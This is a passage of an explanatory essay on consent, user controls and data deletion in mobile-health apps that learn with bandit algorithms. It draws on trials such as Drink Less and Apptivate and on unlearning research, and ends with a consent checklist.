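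People with little money face a different pressure to consent. *Effectiveness of a digital health intervention* reports that the DIAMANTE texting trial recruited some of its diabetes patients through four public primary care clinics. Suppose such a clinic offered a learning app as the only support between appointments. If a patient could get that support only by letting a company learn from her data, she would have to give up privacy that a richer patient could keep, even if the offer added to her options and she were free to refuse.

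Offering an alternative to people who refuse the learning version would cost little. Drink Less gave the standard app to people who declined the trial, and a clinic could send the same library of texts on a fixed schedule. This matters especially for public-clinic patients. In DIAMANTE's bandit group, they gained more steps than participants recruited online, but they may be the least able to refuse or quit.

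### Controls, and what they cost the algorithm

A cooperative user can damage an algorithm's data simply by using the settings, but careful design prevents most of the damage.

When quiet hours prevent the app from sending anything on an evening, the software should record that evening as unavailable and leave it out when comparing evenings with and without a message. Suppose Owen mutes every Friday for ten weeks. On Fridays he has 5 drinks. On other evenings he has 2 without a message and 1.5 with one, and the app sends messages on half of them. The true reduction is 0.5 drinks. If the software counts the ten Fridays as evenings when it chose not to send a message, the average without a message rises to 2.75, and the apparent reduction becomes 1.25.

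A cap limits the total number of messages, but the algorithm may send them all too early in the week. If Owen allows two messages a week and the app has a 60% chance of sending one each evening from Monday, there is an 82% chance that it will have sent both by Thursday night. Lowering the chance to 20% from Monday to Thursday cuts this to 18%. Once the app reaches the cap, it should mark the remaining evenings that week as unavailable.

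Banning a type of message does the user little harm, because the algorithm then has fewer options to learn about. But it slightly distorts the data used to choose messages for everyone else. If the people who hate messages about the harms of alcohol all ban them, the remaining results come from people who tolerate them, and the messages look better than they are. The algorithm should therefore not predict that a new user will respond like those who kept them.

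Rating a message gives users less control than blocking that kind of message. In PEARL, Google's step-count trial, Armento Lee and colleagues let people dismiss messages, rate them with a thumbs up or down and write comments. The algorithm's model used the ratings, but they were not among its most influential inputs. Someone who gives a thumbs down may reasonably expect not to see that kind of message again, so an app should either stop sending such messages or explain that ratings only influence what it sends.

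Choosing the goal is Owen's most important control because it changes the reward. Individual goals also make users harder to compare, since an evening with three drinks is a success for someone aiming at four but a failure for Owen. The app can score each evening against the user's own goal and offer a short menu of goals, so that enough people share each one. It also needs to detect goals that are too easy. If Owen sets a limit of eight drinks and never exceeds it, every evening scores 1 whether or not he gets a message, so the algorithm estimates that messages have no effect.

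If Owen switches off learning but keeps the app, the program should stop making random choices for him, stop updating from his answers and follow a fixed rule that he can read. If 20% of users did this, the team would need 25% more users, or more time, to collect as much data. Another option is to let the program learn only on his phone. Simons, Ligtenberg and colleagues note in *Personalised context-aware digital health interventions* that nobody knows how much data people will give in return for personalisation, and suggest computing on the device as a partial answer. The program would then learn from Owen's data alone, which is slower. But when the Oralytics team simulated its toothbrushing trial after it ended, separate policies for each user did almost as well as a shared one, so the loss may be small.

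If an app makes its controls hard to find, people will use their phone's settings, which the algorithm may not detect. The Drink Less team disabled the app's own notification switch during the trial to keep people on their assigned schedules, but users could still block notifications on the phone. Suppose Owen's first 16 messages save him an average of one drink each, and the app estimates a gain of 0.8 drinks per message. He then blocks notifications, and the app logs another 16 messages that he never sees, with an average gain of zero. Its estimate falls to 0.44, even though the messages he read worked. An app should check whether notifications are on before each decision and treat a blocked phone as unavailable.

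### Apptivate: testing whether choice helps

It is unclear whether people do better when they can overrule an algorithm. Caro, Nguyen and Lipman (2025), in *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior*, set out a trial of this question. Apptivate is a web app that gives university students workouts at three levels of difficulty, which differ in length and rest time. The plan was to randomise 500 students equally among three groups:

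- Students choose the difficulty themselves.
- A bandit recommends a difficulty, and students can accept it or choose another.
- The bandit sets the difficulty, and students can't change it.

The trial lasts 39 days, with ten rounds of three workout days and a rest day between rounds. The bandit uses survey answers about motivation, intentions and confidence, along with past performance, and its reward is whether students complete their workouts.

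Caro and colleagues expect choice to help partly because people value autonomy, and they cite a meta-analysis in which choice improved adherence and reduced dropout across health behaviours. But people may choose what appeals to them over what works. Students who get both a recommendation and a choice could benefit from both, or they could ignore the algorithm's recommendation.

Completion is a doubtful measure of which group does best. Suppose students finish 70% of easy 20-minute workouts and 45% of hard 40-minute ones. They would average 14 minutes of exercise per easy workout assigned and 18 per hard one. A bandit rewarded for completion would still choose the easy setting, and would appear to beat students who chose harder workouts. The trial should therefore also compare total exercise. Its prize lottery also gives students a reason to choose easy workouts, because it favours those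 who complete more in a row.

A pilot in September 2025 tested the app but did not compare the three groups. Galgano Cabrera (2025), in *Evidence-Driven Simulated Data in Reinforcement Learning Training for Personalized mHealth Interventions*, reports on 558 students, fewer than the 800 planned. Workout difficulty was random for three days, and then the algorithm chose it for the next three. Of these students, 252 did not complete the first day's workout and only 50 completed all six days.

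That is a poor sign for a trial more than five times as long, whose sample size allows for at most 20% dropout. People who miss workouts may still stay in the trial, but a bandit learns little about difficulty from people who never start. Caro and colleagues planned the main trial for early 2026 and expected to publish in late 2026, but no results appear to have come out by December 2026.

The trial tests only one kind of control. Students in all three groups supply data, and none can choose their group, so even a clear result will not show what happens when people can switch off learning or keep their data out of other people's recommendations.

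### Leaving after your data have shaped other people's messages

Grace, the user whose 40 messages had an average gain of −0.5 drinks, decides to leave. Suppose the app uses one policy for her and Owen, whose 4 messages had an average gain of +1.0. Their 44 messages have a total gain of −16 drinks, so the policy gives Owen a 12% chance of getting a message.

If the app stops messaging Grace, Owen's chance stays at 12%, even if it also deletes her diary, because the policy uses only the two totals, which still include her data. To remove her influence, the app has to subtract her 40 messages and her −20 drinks from those totals. That leaves 4 messages and a gain of +4, and Owen's chance rises to 76%.

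Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, call this subtraction rollback. For a simple bandit that learns from a fixed dataset, it gives the same result as retraining without the deleted data. The alternative is to add random noise to the algorithm's scores, so that an observer can't easily tell whether the deleted data was included. Noise gave better decisions when the deleted data concerned the best option and the privacy requirement was loose, and rollback was better otherwise. Rollback suits a small app, but the software has to subtract Grace's figures before it deletes the records that contain them.

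Ye and colleagues assume that deletion requests are unrelated to users' results, which is unlikely in a health app. Suppose that messages lead 50 users to have one fewer drink each and another 50 to have half a drink more, so the average reduction is 0.25 drinks. If 30 of the people whom messages harm leave and delete their data, the average reduction among the rest is 0.57 drinks. The app will then send more messages to the next person who resembles those who left. People have a right to leave with their data, but an app can ask whether they will let it keep their results to help others. It should also count the people who leave and report that number with its results.

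Deleting a user's data is harder with a live bandit, because Grace's results affected which evenings Owen got messages, and those evenings are now part of his own data. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) sets a strict standard for this case. After a deletion, the system must behave with the same probabilities as if a fixed dummy user had taken the deleted user's place from the start.

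Their method stores running totals with added noise, chosen so that one person can change the algorithm's output by at most *ρ*. With *T* users, the expected computation needed to remove someone is about *ρ*√(ln *T*) times that of retraining. With 10,000 users and a *ρ* of 0.05, that is about 15%. Lowering *ρ* to 0.01 cuts it to 3%, but the part of the regret that comes from the noise grows fivefold. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that any method with this kind of stability must have some added regret.

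Missing information matters more for Owen's app than computing time, which matters little because a small linear model retrains in seconds. The proof represents each user as a complete record of how they would respond to every possible sequence of actions, but a real app records only what happened. It can't replay Owen's October with different messages to find out what he would have drunk if Grace had never joined. The method also assumes a limited number of situations and one environment that stays the same for all users, so it doesn't cover changing habits or lasting differences between people.

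In a large pool, one person's influence may be too small to matter. If Grace were one of 79 users with equal amounts of data, and the other 78 had an average gain of 0.1, removing her would raise the average from 0.092 to 0.100. Early in a trial, or in a small group of similar users, removing one person could noticeably change the messages other people get.

The law does not clearly require a team to remove a person's influence on a model. Nguyen-Tang and Arora cite the GDPR and California's privacy law as reasons to do so, but Article 17 of the GDPR refers to erasing personal data. Owen's individual estimate is clearly personal data. An average over hundreds of people may not be, although the European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of identifying people or extracting their data is very small. Article 17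 also has an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. In the US, researchers may generally keep data collected before a participant withdrew, and FDA policy requires them to keep it in the trials the agency regulates.

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy algorithms. In 2022 the FTC settled a case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to delete the data and any algorithms built from them. The case concerned unlawful collection, so it doesn't establish what a company owes to someone who consented and later left. But it shows that a team that trains a policy on data collected without valid consent can be made to delete the whole policy.

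Deleting Grace's data also conflicts with good trial practice, because reviewers need saved data to re-run past decisions, and her records helped to produce the decisions about Owen. A trial can keep a coded copy for auditing that the live algorithm can't access, if it tells people before they join. An honest promise to Grace would be: "If you leave, messages stop today. We will remove your answers from the program at Sunday's update. We can't undo messages already sent to other people or results already published."

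### Consent checklist for the 6 pm message

Before sign-up:

- Write down the range that Owen is agreeing to: one planning message, sent at 6 pm with a chance between 20% and 80%.
- Prepare a version with the same message on a fixed schedule for anyone who refuses learning, at the same price.
- Name the person or committee that has reviewed the plan, including for a commercial app.

At sign-up, in the morning if possible:

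- Ask separately for consent to collect drinks and stress scores, to randomise each evening, and to let the program change its odds. Leave every box unticked.
- Explain what happens if Owen reports that he is in danger, and who sees the report.
- Check his age, and don't enrol anyone under 18 without a plan for parental permission, assent and privacy at home.

Within the first week:

- Ask whether the program may use his answers to choose other people's messages. If he refuses, let it learn from his data alone.
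- Show him the settings for quiet hours, a weekly cap, his drinking limit, learning and leaving, and let him test one.

While he uses the app:

- Carry out any request to reduce or stop messages at once, at any hour. Confirm any evening request to share more data the next morning.
- Log muted, capped and blocked evenings as unavailable.
- Ask again before changing the reward, the data, the limits on the odds or the kinds of message.

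When he leaves:

- Offer separate choices to stop messages, stop data collection, delete his records and remove his results from the shared policy.
- Subtract his results before deleting the records, re-run the update without them, and confirm the date to him.
- Tell him which copies remain, why, and when the team will destroy them.
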